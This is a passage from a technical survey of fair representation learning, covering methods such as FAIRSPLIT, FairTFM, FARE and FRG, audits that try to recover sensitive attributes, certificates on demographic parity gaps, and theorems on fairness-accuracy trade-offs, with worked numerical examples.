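When the task was to predict from a celebrity's photograph whether someone had labelled the person attractive, the demographic parity gap between men and women fell from 52.8 percentage points to 18.3. Average precision, which measures how well the scores rank positive cases above negative ones, fell from 84.5% to 80.4%. Applying the HSIC penalty to the whole embedding, with no Sensitive Space, left a gap of 26.6 points at similar average precision.

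Shkabrii and colleagues also tried a transfer task with CLIP. They trained the Fair Space to predict high cheekbones, froze it and trained a new linear classifier on it to predict whether a person was young. The gap was 9.1 points, compared with 21.4 for the same design without a fairness constraint.

On Adult, the gap fell from 19.4 points to 1.0 when the classifier used a threshold of 0.5, but it was still 19.8 points at the worst possible threshold. A data producer cannot choose its users' thresholds, so the larger figure is the relevant one. The method's theoretical bound does not rule out large gaps, because it covers only linear classifiers and limits the difference between average scores before any threshold is applied. A nonlinear model could still recover S from the Fair Space.

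The method is also sensitive to missing or incorrect values of S. The gap rose from 18.3 to 28.0 points when 30% of the photographs had no recorded sex, and the benefit disappeared when 30% were labelled with the wrong sex.

### Foundation models that accept any sensitive attribute

All the encoders described so far must be retrained for each dataset and each choice of S. Kenfack and colleagues trained a tabular foundation model, FairTFM, to produce fair embeddings for tables and sensitive attributes that were not in its training data. A bank would only need to mark sex as the sensitive attribute in the labelled examples it supplies.

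They trained the model on 300,000 artificial tables, each with 150 rows. For each table, the procedure picks a random feature as S, removes it from the other features and divides it into groups if it is continuous. The model receives S and Y for some rows and predicts both for the rest.

FairTFM places a gradient reversal layer between the shared network and the part that predicts S, because S changes from table to table and a separate adversary would need new training for each one. In each training step, the gradient improves the part that predicts S. The layer then multiplies the gradient by −1 before it reaches the shared network, so the same step makes S harder to predict from the embedding. A weight λ sets the strength of this effect.

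Kenfack and colleagues tested the model on 120 tasks built from American census data, combining five prediction problems, three sensitive attributes and eight states.

| Model | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2.5, a leading model with no fairness constraint | 77.0% | 0.121 |
| FairTFM, λ = 0.7 | 72.9% | 0.077 |
| FairTFM, λ = 25 | 68.8% | 0.059 |

Part of the difference in accuracy comes from FairTFM's much smaller underlying network. A version of that network trained without the fairness components had about the same accuracy as FairTFM with λ = 0.7, but larger gaps.

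They also gave the embeddings to other classifiers, as a data producer would, in the experiment on Alabama incomes that showed the CorrelationRemover's trouble with XGBoost. They trained logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost separately on the original features, FairTFM's embeddings, LFR's prototypes and the CorrelationRemover's output, with sex, race or age as S. FairTFM's combinations of accuracy and fairness were competitive with all three classifiers, and better than LFR's throughout when the classifier was XGBoost and S was sex.

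A further test measured how well a trained model could tell the groups apart, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.783 with the original features and 0.746 with the unconstrained network's embeddings, but 0.542 with FairTFM's embeddings at λ = 25. At λ = 0.7, the corresponding score for predicting income fell only from 0.834 to 0.805.

FairTFM's embeddings are less general than the Z a credit bureau would want to release. The model computes them from examples that include Y, so the bureau would need its customers' repayment records and a separate version of the embeddings for each task. The fairness criterion is also ambiguous. Kenfack and colleagues define a fair representation as one independent of S among people with the same outcome, which corresponds to equalized odds. But the part of the model that predicts S does not receive the new person's outcome, so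 training pushes the embedding towards demographic parity.

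## Testing and certifying a cleaned representation

The losses used to train neural encoders only approximate how much Z reveals about S, so the producer has to check the finished encoder separately. The usual check is an audit, in which someone freezes the encoder, trains a new model to predict S from Z, and measures that model's balanced accuracy on people who were not in its training data.

An audit can prove that S leaks but can't rule out a leak. If the new model scores 0.60, Z permits a demographic parity gap of at least 2 × 0.60 − 1 = 0.20, apart from sampling error. If it scores 0.50, a different model or a larger dataset might still reveal a leak. To rule out larger gaps, the producer needs a certificate, which gives an upper limit, with a stated confidence, on the gap of every downstream classifier.

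### Attackers that succeed after the adversary has failed

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether an adversary's failure during training means that S is gone. They trained encoders to predict either whether a Twitter message was positive or negative, judging by emojis they had removed from it, or whether it mentioned another user. The sensitive attribute S was the author's race, sex or age group. They balanced the data so that a random guess about S was right half the time.

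In one run, the adversary's accuracy at guessing race was 49.0%, which looks like perfect cleaning. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new network, the attacker, on its output. The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary and used the same messages, but its accuracy was 56.0%. The other combinations gave similar results.

| Task and sensitive attribute | Attacker's accuracy, no adversary in training | Attacker's accuracy, adversary in training | Parity gap that the leak permits |
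|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 0.12 |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 0.26 |
| Mentions, sex | 60.1% | 58.5% | 0.17 |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 0.15 |

The adversary removed some of the information in each case, but much less than its own score suggested. One likely reason is that the adversary trained against an encoder that kept changing, while the attacker trained against a fixed one. Elazar and Goldberg also found that the messages from which attackers consistently guessed the author's race contained rarer words. They suspect that these words appeared too rarely in training for the encoder to learn to hide what they reveal.

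Elazar and Goldberg tried to strengthen the adversary by enlarging it, giving it more weight or using several at once. Five adversaries reduced the attacker's accuracy at predicting race from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the encoder could not learn its main task. No setting worked best in every case, and none stopped protected information from leaking. They concluded that a producer should never rely on the adversary's score and should test the encoder with a separately trained attacker, preferably on new data.

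An attacker's measured accuracy depends heavily on which new data it is tested on. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019), Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues repeated the experiments on sex and age. The attackers were correct about 53% to 54% of the time on messages by other people in the same collection. On other collections of tweets, blogs, hotel reviews and social media posts, they mostly did no better than chance. They had apparently learned patterns peculiar to one sample, such as a topic that happened to be popular with one age group. Even attackers trained on encoders without an adversary mostly failed on the other collections.

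An audit can therefore also exaggerate the harm to future applicants. But Barrett and colleagues reused attackers trained on the original tweets. A user who knew the groups of some of its own customers could train a new attacker on their data and might find different patterns. Barrett and colleagues also did not retest race, for which the leaks had been larger. The race labels came from a model that used the words of each message as well as the author's location, so language predicted them unusually well.

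### An automated search for S

Most researchers audit their encoders with a few classifiers they choose themselves, which makes results hard to compare. In *10 Years of Fair Representations*, Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) replaced these hand-picked classifiers with automated machine learning, software that tries many model types and settings and keeps the best.

They tested eight methods on six datasets: Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, a bank's marketing records, and ACSIncome data from Alaska and Hawaii. For each method and dataset, they split the data 15 times and tried 100 settings on each split. They then retrained the best version with eleven weights on fairness, from none to the maximum, and used the automated search to predict S from each resulting Z. The project took about 225,000 model fits, plus 110,000 in the automated searches.

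The results depended on the type of encoder. As the weight on fairness rose, the search predicted S at close to chance level on four methods. Two were variational autoencoders, which draw Z at random. The other two used neurons that output only 0 or 1, set by a random draw in one method and by rounding in the other. The success of the rounding version suggests that coarse values can hide S even without randomness.

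The search did clearly better than chance at many or all weights on the other four methods: an adversarial classifier, a normalizing-flow method, a method that penalises maximum mean discrepancy, and the AIF360 version of LFR, which releases prototype probabilities rather than a randomly drawn prototype. All four always give the same person the same finely graded Z.

A producer must test Z as well as the decisions. On COMPAS, the adversarial classifier had the best combination of accuracy and fair decisions of all eight methods, but its representation still revealed race. Cerrato and colleagues suggest that some decisions look fair because the final classifier is weak. When S and Y are correlated, a classifier that predicts Y badly also tends to treat the groups alike, whatever information Z contains. A better classifier trained on the same Z may treat them differently.

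### Why a one-to-one encoder removes nothing

Suppose a lender records income and debts in whole thousands of dollars, and nobody owes more than $10,000. An encoder computes

Z = income + debts / 1000

The encoder turns an applicant's income of 52 and debts of 7 into the single number 52.007, but anyone can read both features from it. If debts reveal an applicant's group, the representation Z reveals it equally well.

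Cerrato and colleagues proved a general version of this. If a deterministic encoder never gives two different records the same Z, then

I(Z; S) = I(X; S)

The proof uses entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty. Mutual information can be written as

I(Z; S) = H(Z) + H(S) − H(Z, S)

A one-to-one encoder only relabels the records, so H(Z) = H(X) and H(Z, S) = H(X, S), and therefore I(Z; S) = I(X; S). The largest possible parity gap is also the same for Z and X, because a user who can undo the encoder can apply to Z any rule they could have applied to X.

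A neural network builds Z in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds constants and applies an activation function to every number. Common activation functions such as tanh and the sigmoid are strictly increasing, so they never give two different numbers the same output. But the matrix can do this to different records. A matrix of zeros, for example, gives everyone the same Z. The theorem of Cerrato and colleagues therefore needs a condition on the weights, but it states none.

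They rely on *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020), which showed that such networks are one-to-one for almost all weight matrices, even if later layers have fewer neurons. "Almost all" means that weights drawn at random have zero probability of merging two records. The result holds for a finite list of possible records, like the incomes and debts above, but no continuous function can compress two continuous features into one number without merging some values.

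Training also does not choose weights at random, so an encoder that learns to hide S may move towards the exceptional matrices that merge records. LEACE computes such a matrix directly, and in the earlier example it gave (5, 1) and (3, 1) the same representation. The theorem therefore explains why a typical deterministic network does not remove information, but it does not rule out networks that do.

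There are several ways around it.

- **Rounding** merges nearby values. If the encoder rounds 52.007 down to 52, the debts are gone and the income remains. Computers round every number, but usually too finely to help.
- **Noise** makes nearby values hard to tell apart. Suppose income is distributed identically in both groups and is unrelated to debts. Adding normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 to Z then limits the parity gap to 0.004, at the cost of blurring incomes by about $1,000.
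- **Non-invertible layers** merge values by design. The activation function ReLU, for instance, turns every negative number into zero.
- **An encoder that uses S** can treat identical records differently. Fair normalizing flows are one-to-one within each group, but they can still give both groups the same distribution of Z.

Encoders that the theorem does not cover can still leak S for other reasons. Cerrato and colleagues also tested their adversarial classifier with ReLU, and it still did not consistently remove S. Their flow-based method breaks the one-to-one link by setting one coordinate to zero, but S leaked on all six datasets.

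An audit may miss information that the theorem proves is present. A network that receives 52.007 may make little use of the last three digits, but a user can detect them easily by multiplying Z by 1,000, as in the rescaling test of Gupta and colleagues.

Measuring how much information about X remains in Z does not solve the problem either. *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications* (2021) explains that if the features are continuous and the network is deterministic, I(X; Z) is infinite for common activation functions. I(X; Z) therefore can't measure how much the network has discarded.

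### Why a sample cannot certify every encoder

Gitiaux and Rangwala proved that if an encoder has too many possible output values, a producer cannot replace the audit by estimating each group's distribution over Z from a sample and computing the total variation distance T between them.

Suppose Z has a million equally common values, and everyone with a particular value belongs to the same group, but there is no pattern to which values belong to which group. Anyone who knew the full list could identify every person's group, so T is 1. A producer with a sample of 10,000 people has seen at most 1% of the values. The chance that a new person has an unseen value is at least

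(1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000 = 0.99

For those people, the producer's best model can only guess at random. On average, its gap will be at most 0.01, although the true maximum is 1. A user with the same small sample could do no better, but one with far more records could find a larger gap.

Real data is rarely so irregular, but a certificate that makes no assumptions about the population must still cover such cases. The producer therefore has to restrict the encoder, for example by limiting the number of possible values or adding noise.

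### FARE: a certificate from a limited number of cells

Jovanović and colleagues limited the number of values Z can take. Their method, FARE, sorts people into cells and gives everyone in a cell the same Z. They wanted a certificate that holds for the producer's actual sample, any population and any downstream classifier, and that is small enough to be useful on real data. Earlier work failed at least one of these requirements. For example, the bounds from McNamara and colleagues and from LAFTR depend on the best possible adversary, which nobody can compute for an ordinary neural encoder.

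FARE creates the cells with a decision tree. The tree repeatedly splits people by one feature at a time, such as whether they are older than 24, and each final branch is a cell. It chooses the splits that give the lowest average value of

(1 − γ) × 2y(1 − y) + γ × (0.5 − 2s(1 − s))

where y is the share of people in a branch with a positive label, s is the share who belong to group B, and γ sets the weight on fairness. The first term is small when people in a branch have the same label, and the second is small when the groups are evenly mixed. With γ = 0.5, a branch where 80% repay and half belong to group B scores 0.16. A branch where 95% repay but only 10% belong to group B scores 0.21, so the tree prefers the first despite its less predictable labels.

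The certificate starts from the best adversary's balanced accuracy, which sets the limit on every classifier's gap. For a finite number of cells, Jovanović and colleagues write it as

BA = Σ pᵢ × max( aᵢ / 2a, bᵢ / 2b )

Here pᵢ is the share of people in cell i, aᵢ and bᵢ are the shares of groups A and B within that cell, and a and b are their shares in the whole population. The producer knows none of these exactly, so it bounds them in three steps.

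The encoder with three values from the earlier example has a true maximum gap of 0.20. Suppose the producer has 30,000 records in three sets of 10,000, and every set happens to match the population exactly. The producer wants 95% confidence, so it splits the allowed 5% chance of error into 1% for the first step, 3% for the second and 1% for the third.

**Group shares.** The training set contains 5,000 people from each group. An exact confidence interval for a proportion shows that each group makes up at least 48.71% of the population, so 1/(2a) and 1/(2b) are both at most 1 / (2 × 0.4871) = 1.0265. The producer can reuse the training data here because the tree doesn't affect the sizes of the groups.

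For each cell, the producer then computes an upper limit on each group's share, using a validation set that it did not use to build the tree. It multiplies each limit by 1.0265 and keeps the larger result.

| Cell | People | Larger group's share | Upper limit on that share | Limit for the cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 62.5% | 64.5% | 0.662 |
| 2 | 3,000 | 50.0% | 52.4% | 0.538 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 66.7% | 68.9% | 0.707 |

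**The average over cells.** The producer uses the third set to estimate how common each cell is. The average limit is 0.4 × 0.662 + 0.3 × 0.538 + 0.3 × 0.707 = 0.638. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average can stray from the true one, adds

(0.707 − 0.538) × √( ln(1/0.01) / (2 × 10,000) ) = 0.003

The balanced accuracy is therefore at most 0.641, and the certified limit on the gap is 2 × 0.641 − 1 = 0.28. With 1,000 people in each set, the limit would be 0.47, and with 100,000 it would be 0.23.

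Using more cells lets Z carry more information about Y but loosens the certificate, because each cell contains fewer people and the producer has to divide the permitted error among more cells. The procedure needs only independent samples of people's cells and groups, so it would also work for LFR if the encoder released one randomly drawn prototype per person.

Jovanović and colleagues tested FARE on Heritage Health, with age as the sensitive attribute. A neural network trained on one representation predicted patients' illness scores with 79.3% accuracy. Its measured parity gap was 26.2%, and the certified limit was 39.1%. They then trained 24 other classifiers of various types on the same representation, half to be accurate and half to be as unfair as possible. Some had a larger gap than the original network, including some trained only for accuracy, but all stayed below 39.1%.

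A certificate is less useful when its limit is high. A limit of 39.1% would still let a lender approve 70% of one group and 31% of the other. FARE did better on the nationwide version of ACSIncome, which has more data. One representation with six cells had a gap of 0.5% and an accuracy of 75.1%. A person can read the cells directly. For example, one cell consists of people over 24 with at least a bachelor's degree who work in management, business or science. Across the main experiments, grouping people into cells reduced the best achievable accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points.

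The certified limits were much looser when the researchers transferred representations to five new tasks on Heritage Health, each predicting a particular medical condition. When they chose the most accurate result for each task with a measured gap of at most 0.20, the representations used had certified limits between 0.48 and 0.73. When they required a gap of at most 0.05, the limits ranged from 0.12 to 0.57. A classifier for one condition could therefore have a measured gap below 0.05 while the producer could promise only that no other classifier's gap would exceed 0.57.

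### Guarantees from added noise

Gitiaux and Rangwala kept a neural encoder and added normally distributed noise to its output. Z can still take any value, but many other people could plausibly have produced any given person's Z, so a sample is more informative about the whole population. The producer estimates each group's distribution by placing a bell curve around the encoder's output for every person in the sample, then guesses the group with the higher estimated density at a given Z. This requires no adversary, and training can directly minimise the resulting estimate of the gap.

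They proved that the average error of this estimate is at most

2 × exp( r² / 2 ) × ( 1/√n₀ + 1/√n₁ )

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of people in the two groups, and r is the largest possible length of the encoder's output divided by the standard deviation of the noise. With 10,000 people in each group and r = 1, the error is at most 0.07. With r = 3, the formula gives 3.6, which is useless because no gap can exceed 1. The producer would need about 30 million people in each group to bring it back to 0.07. A strong guarantee therefore requires noise about as large as the signal.

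Gitiaux and Rangwala compared the producer's estimate of the gap with the gap that a new network achieved when predicting S. They used two artificial datasets. In the first, the groups were points on two rolled-up sheets, slightly displaced from each other. In the second, the data were images and S was the shape shown.

| Data | Method | Producer's estimate of the gap | Gap achieved by a new network |
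|---|---|---|---|
| Rolled sheets | Cross-entropy adversary | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Rolled sheets | LAFTR's adversary | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| Rolled sheets | Added noise | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Images | Cross-entropy adversary | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| Images | LAFTR's adversary | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| Images | Added noise | 0.14 | 0.20 |

The adversaries detected almost no leakage in representations from which S could be predicted well. Adding noise made their estimates of leakage far more reliable, but the new network still slightly exceeded them. On the rolled sheets, noise also made the original data much harder to reconstruct. On Adult and Heritage Health, the estimate was too low with little noise, but with enough noise it exceeded the gaps of all the networks tested.

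Jovanović and colleagues object that the formula limits only the average error over many possible samples. A producer has one sample, which may be unusually misleading, so the formula does not give the producer a certificate with 95% confidence.

### FRG: choosing the gap and the confidence in advance

With FARE, the producer trains an encoder and then finds out what limit it can certify. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* presents FRG, a method that lets the user set two requirements before training: the largest acceptable gap, ε, and the largest acceptable probability of exceeding it, δ. FRG returns an encoder that meets both requirements or reports "No Solution Found".

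The method first splits the data into two parts. In the experiments, 90% went to candidate selection, which trains a variational autoencoder to keep as much information about X as possible while staying within the permitted gap. After each training step, this stage updates a trial adversary and estimates whether the encoder would pass the final test. Reusing the same data many times makes these estimates too optimistic, so the method widens their margin of error to compensate.

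FRG then freezes the candidate encoder and trains a separate adversary to predict S from Z, still using the first part of the data. This adversary is also looking for the largest parity gap, because for any yes-or-no prediction Ŷ

gap = | Cov(Ŷ, S) | / Var(S)

where Cov is the covariance, which measures how far the two vary together, and Var is the variance. The final test applies the adversary to the remaining 10% of the data, which neither the encoder nor the adversary has used.

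Suppose this held-out data contains 1,000 people from each group, and the adversary guesses "group B" for 52% of group B and 46% of group A, a difference of 0.06. FRG pairs each person in one group with someone in the other and uses Student's t-test to calculate a confidence interval, which runs from 0.023 to 0.097 for δ = 0.1. The encoder passes if the user allowed a gap of 0.10, but if the limit was 0.08, FRG returns no solution.

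FRG does not try another candidate after a failure, because repeated tests would invalidate the stated confidence. If unfair encoders each have a 10% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes in 20 independent tests is 88%.

The paper compares FRG on three datasets with six other methods, including FARE, LAFTR and the methods of Moyer et al. and Gupta et al. Each method was trained on 20 randomly drawn training sets, with δ fixed at 0.1 and several values of ε. FRG kept the measured gap within ε in at least 90% of trials and returned a solution at least 90% of the time.

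Most of the other methods exceeded the limit more often, especially when ε was small or when the new task was to predict S. Several exceeded it even though the researchers had chosen settings that met it on validation data. FARE stayed within the limit, and so did the method of Moyer and colleagues on two of the datasets, but FRG's representations usually supported better predictions. Twenty trials are too few to confirm a failure rate of 10% precisely, because a method that fails 13% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of passing all of them.

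FARE and FRG also offer different kinds of guarantee. FARE's certified limits were often several times larger than the ε that FRG accepted, but they cover every classifier. FRG's proof assumes the best possible adversary, but in practice the adversary is a neural network that only approximates it. The confidence interval allows for chance in the held-out data, but not for a weak adversary. If the network finds a difference of 0.06 where a better model would find 0.30, the encoder can pass a limit of 0.10 however much data the producer holds out. Elazar and Goldberg's attackers succeeded in this kind of situation, although FRG reduces the risk by training its final adversary on a frozen encoder. The t-test also assumes independent records and a sample large enough for averages to follow a normal distribution.

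An earlier version of FRG, described in *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (Luo, Hoag and Thomas, 2023), did not need an optimal adversary. It tested an upper bound on the mutual information between Z and S, then used the formula of Gupta and colleagues to convert that bound into a limit on the gap. For two equal groups and a limit of 0.10, the mutual information must be below 0.00125 nats. The 2025 paper abandons this approach because such bounds are usually too loose to leave Z useful. The newer version offers smaller limits but assumes that the adversary is optimal, which the producer cannot verify.

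### How much data a guarantee needs

Research in 2026 has clarified how the cost of a guarantee depends on the size of the groups. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) asks how many records are enough for a model's parity gap in its training data to carry over to the population with an added error of at most γ. The sufficient number is proportional to

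(1/γ²) × (1/p₀ + 1/p₁)²

where p₀ and p₁ are the groups' shares of the population. Halving the permitted error requires four times as many records. If the rest of the formula stays the same, a group that makes up 10% of the population requires 7.7 times as many records as two equal groups would, and a group that makes up 1% requires 638 times as many. The result concerns the model being trained, not every classifier that someone might train on Z. FARE faces a similar problem, because for a group with a 10% share it multiplies any uncertainty about that group's share of a cell by at least five.

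The paper also derives a limit based on mutual information, which requires more data as the number of possible outputs grows. Merging outputs reduces the amount of data needed, but the guarantee then no longer covers differences within a merged category.

Shkabrii and colleagues took a different approach with FAIRSPLIT, which moves sensitive information to a separate part of the embedding. They proved that the largest difference between any two groups' average scores is limited by a quantity proportional to

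√(number of coordinates in the Fair Space) × √HSIC

where HSIC is the dependence between those coordinates and S. The producer can calculate the limit after training, for any number of groups. If it moves half the coordinates out of the Fair Space and the dependence stays the same, the limit falls by 29%. This is easier to apply to a large embedding than FARE's cells, but a bound on linear classifiers' average scores does not replace a certificate for users who choose their own models and thresholds.

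## What fairness costs in accuracy, and what fails when the task or population changes

Even a data producer with a reliable certificate has to tell its customers how much accuracy they will lose. If the groups' base rates differ, part of that loss is unavoidable.

### The least error that parity permits

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that for every classifier

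error rate in group A + error rate in group B ≥ difference in base rates − demographic parity gap

Suppose 30% of job applicants in group A and 10% in group B are qualified. A classifier that makes no mistakes approves exactly these shares, which are the groups' base rates, and each mistake adds or removes one approval. To approve 20% of group A, for instance, a classifier must be wrong about at least 10% of the group. A group's approval rate therefore differs from its base rate by at most the classifier's error rate on that group.

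The difference between the two groups' base rates is at most the sum of three gaps: between A's base rate and A's approval rate, between A's approval rate and B's approval rate, and between B's approval rate and B's base rate. The second is the parity gap, and the first and third are at most the error rates for A and B, respectively, which gives the inequality.

With perfect parity, the error rates in this example add up to at least 20 percentage points. Each of the following rules satisfies parity and has the fewest errors possible at its approval rate.

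| Share approved in each group | Error rate in group A | Error rate in group B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 20% | 20 |
| 20% | 10% | 10% | 20 |
| 10% | 20% | 0% | 20 |
| 0% | 30% | 10% | 40 |

At least one group must have an error rate of 10% or more, but the overall error rate can be much lower. If group A has 900 applicants and group B has 100, approving 30% of each gives an overall error rate of 2%, although the decision is wrong for 20% of group B.

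Allowing a parity gap of 0.05 lowers the minimum sum of the groups' error rates to 15 points. With cleaned data Z, a minimum applies to every user, even one who does not care about parity, because no classifier's gap can exceed T, the total variation distance between the groups' distributions of Z. The error rates therefore add up to at least the difference in base rates minus T.

Zhao and Gordon presented their theorem as the first to quantify this trade-off. A reviewer for NeurIPS 2019, which published the paper, disagreed and cited earlier work by Menon and Williamson.

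Real classifiers usually make more mistakes than the theorem's minimum. Zhao and Gordon trained neural networks on the Adult dataset, where 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women had high incomes, and gave increasing weight to an adversary trained to predict sex. The last column is calculated from the theorem.

| Weight on the adversary | Parity gap | Overall error rate | Sum of men's and women's error rates | Smallest possible sum |
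|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.189 | 15.7% | 27.5 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.113 | 16.2% | 28.6 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 16.6% | 29.5 | 16.5 |
| 50 | 0.028 | 20.1% | 36.0 | 16.9 |

A weight of 5 removed more than four fifths of the gap and added less than one percentage point to the overall error rate. The original network already made far more mistakes than the theorem requires, so it could reduce the gap largely by making different mistakes. Raising the weight to 50 hardly reduced the gap further but added another 3.5 points to the error rate. The theorem does not explain that increase, because the minimum error it requires barely changed.

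The difference between men's and women's error rates stayed between 10.6 and 11.6 points at every setting. A follow-up paper, *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019), proposes equal error rates, or accuracy parity, as an alternative to demographic parity because a perfect classifier satisfies it even when base rates differ. Zhao and Gordon proved that the difference in error rates is at most the sum of T, the noise in the labels, and the disagreement between the best rules for the two groups. But this sum is never smaller than the difference in base rates. On Adult the upper limit is therefore at least 19.7 points, which is more than the difference the network had with no adversary.

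Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, extended the trade-off to demographic parity and equalized odds together. For a yes-or-no decision, their result is that in each group

| true positive rate − false positive rate | ≤ (parity gap + odds gap) / difference in base rates

where the odds gap is the larger of the differences between the groups' true positive rates and between their false positive rates. In the hiring example, a classifier that approves 80% of qualified and 20% of unqualified applicants in one group needs gaps that add up to at least 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. If both gaps are zero, it approves qualified and unqualified people equally often.

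Smola and Smola conclude too broadly that fair feature learning, as researchers usually pose it, is impossible. Most methods aim for only one of the two criteria. In an earlier example, where half of each group had Z = 1 and all of those people repaid their loans, the representation satisfied parity exactly and was still very informative.

In their experiments, adversarial, variational and prototype encoders trained on Adult, COMPAS and Californian census incomes lost more predictive power than fairness required, which is a more practical reason for producers to be concerned. Most of the results fell well below the limit. Decision rules with a separate, partly random threshold for each group reached it, up to the point where stronger predictions required giving up equalized odds.

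### When the recorded labels are biased

All these results measure accuracy against the recorded label Y. If Y is wrong more often for one group, some of the apparent loss in accuracy comes from wrong labels rather than worse predictions.

Suppose the records list 30% of group A and 10% of group B as qualified, but past managers wrongly rated some qualified people in group B as unqualified. The table shows how the minimum total error under parity depends on the share of group B that was actually qualified.

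| Truly qualified in group A | Truly qualified in group B | Minimum error against the records | Minimum error against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 20 points | 20 points |
| 30% | 20% | 20 points | 10 points |
| 30% | 30% | 20 points | 0 points |

In the last row, a classifier that approves exactly the qualified people satisfies parity. Measured against the records, it misclassifies 20% of group B, so an employer that trusted the records would instead choose a classifier that repeats the managers' mistakes.

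The employer can't determine from the records alone which row applies. It would need other evidence, such as a fresh assessment of a random sample of rejected applicants. The source of the label also matters. A hiring record is someone's judgement and a re-arrest depends partly on where the police patrol, whereas a bank observes missed loan payments, though only among people it lent to.

Researchers disagree about which fairness measure should be the default. McNamara and colleagues note that measures such as demographic parity, which do not depend on past decisions, may be more suitable when those decisions were biased. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, instead treat a perfectly accurate decision as fair. Their example is a court that convicts every criminal and nobody else. This is persuasive if the court knows who committed the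 crimes, but a classifier trained on past convictions only has data on who was convicted.

### What the user loses by not being trusted

A trusted bank that chose parity for itself would also face Zhao and Gordon's minimum. Receiving Z in place of X adds the cost of mistrust, the loss in the combined score for accuracy and fairness described earlier. McNamara and colleagues proved that

cost of mistrust ≤ (l_Y + λ × l_S) × average distance between original and cleaned records

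Here l_Y is the most that a person's chance of repaying can change per unit of distance between records, l_S is the corresponding maximum for the chance of belonging to one of the groups, and λ is the weight on fairness. The limit holds because the bank could apply its best rule for X to the cleaned records. If a small change in a record reverses the decision, the person was close to the rule's threshold, and a wrong decision about them adds little to the expected loss.

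Suppose the chance of repaying changes by at most 1 percentage point per $1,000 of income, and the chance of belonging to group A by at most 2 points. With λ = 0.5 and an average change of $3,000 in income, the score worsens by at most (0.01 + 0.5 × 0.02) × 3 = 0.06. The score in the paper's experiments includes half the error rate, so 0.06 is equivalent to 12 more errors per 100 people. A producer without repayment records cannot estimate l_Y, the limit on how fast the chance of repaying changes with income, so the bank would have to estimate it.

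McNamara and colleagues tested an adversarial encoder on the Adult and COMPAS data. As they put more weight on hiding S, the largest possible parity gap fell and the cost of mistrust rose, but the error in predicting Y rose only slightly, and least on Adult. They suggest that features unrelated to S may be enough to predict Y. However, Adult is a lenient test because its income threshold is high.

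The loss of accuracy can be much greater when many firms use the same Z. Maio and Chaintreau (2020), in *Incentives Needed for Low-Cost Fair Lateral Data Reuse*, studied a publisher that hides group membership by giving the same Z to people from different groups. Each firm must then treat those people alike. Suppose there are 100 people in each group, and each firm wants to select half of the population, with choices unrelated to the other firms'. For one firm, the publisher can pair almost everyone in group A with someone in group B whom the firm would treat the same way. For ten firms, there are 1,024 possible combinations of decisions, and only about 9% of people in group A have an exact match in group B. Every other pair forces at least one firm to make a mistake.

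In Maio and Chaintreau's model, this extra cost grows exponentially with the number of firms, while the cost of parity itself grows only linearly. They propose releasing data that may reveal group membership, but on which each firm's most profitable choice satisfies parity. With high probability, this removed the extra cost in their model. But the publisher has to know how the firms make money, and a new firm with different aims might profit from an unfair choice. The scheme also doesn't protect against a malicious user.

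### A population on which any rule fails

A representation that satisfies parity in one population may violate it in another. Lechner and colleagues proved that any classifier that does not give everyone the same decision has a demographic parity gap of 1 on some population.

Any classifier that approves some people and refuses others will treat the groups unequally in some population. It must either approve someone in group A and refuse someone in group B, or do the reverse. If half of a population has the first person's record and half has the second's, the classifier approves everyone in one group and no one in the other.

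Any encoder that gives at least two people different values of Z allows such a classifier. Suppose that 60% of each group in the producer's data own their homes, and that Z records only home ownership. T is zero, so no user can create a gap in that data. But if all the applicants from group A at one bank branch are homeowners and all those from group B are tenants, a rule that approves homeowners has a gap of 1 there.

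Lechner and colleagues illustrate the danger with a dataset of 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, and a local bank branch with 80 applicants from the first group and 37 from the second. They argue that the relevant ratio is the branch's, which the designer of the representation could not have known.

This example does not fit their definition of the gap, which compares the share approved within each group. If 60% of each group own their homes, the branch has 48 homeowners among the 80 applicants in one group and about 22 among the 37 in the other. Approving homeowners then gives both groups a rate of about 60%, whatever their relative sizes. The gap appears only when the composition of a group changes. If most of the 37 applicants are recent graduates and only 10 own their homes, the second group's approval rate falls to 27% and the gap is 0.33.

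Small samples also produce gaps that no guarantee about a population can prevent. Even if the applicants are a random sample from a population with perfect parity, the two groups' approval rates at a branch of this size will differ by about 8 percentage points on average.

The construction assumes that an encoder always gives the same person the same Z. An encoder that adds enough noise can limit the gap on every population at once. Local differential privacy, described earlier, does this, but it also makes good and bad borrowers hard to tell apart.

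### Why equalized odds ties a representation to one task

Equalized odds depends on the true outcome, so a new task can break it even if the population stays the same.

Suppose 100 people in each group take out a loan and an insurance policy.

| Outcome | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repays the loan, makes a claim | 7 | 5 |
| Repays the loan, makes no claim | 63 | 45 |
| Defaults, makes a claim | 12 | 20 |
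| Defaults, makes no claim | 18 | 30 |

A bank that used claims to predict repayment would satisfy equalized odds, because in both groups 10% of those who repay and 40% of those who default make a claim. An insurer that used repayment to predict claims would violate it, because among people who make a claim, 37% of group A repaid (7 of 19) but 20% of group B did (5 of 25).

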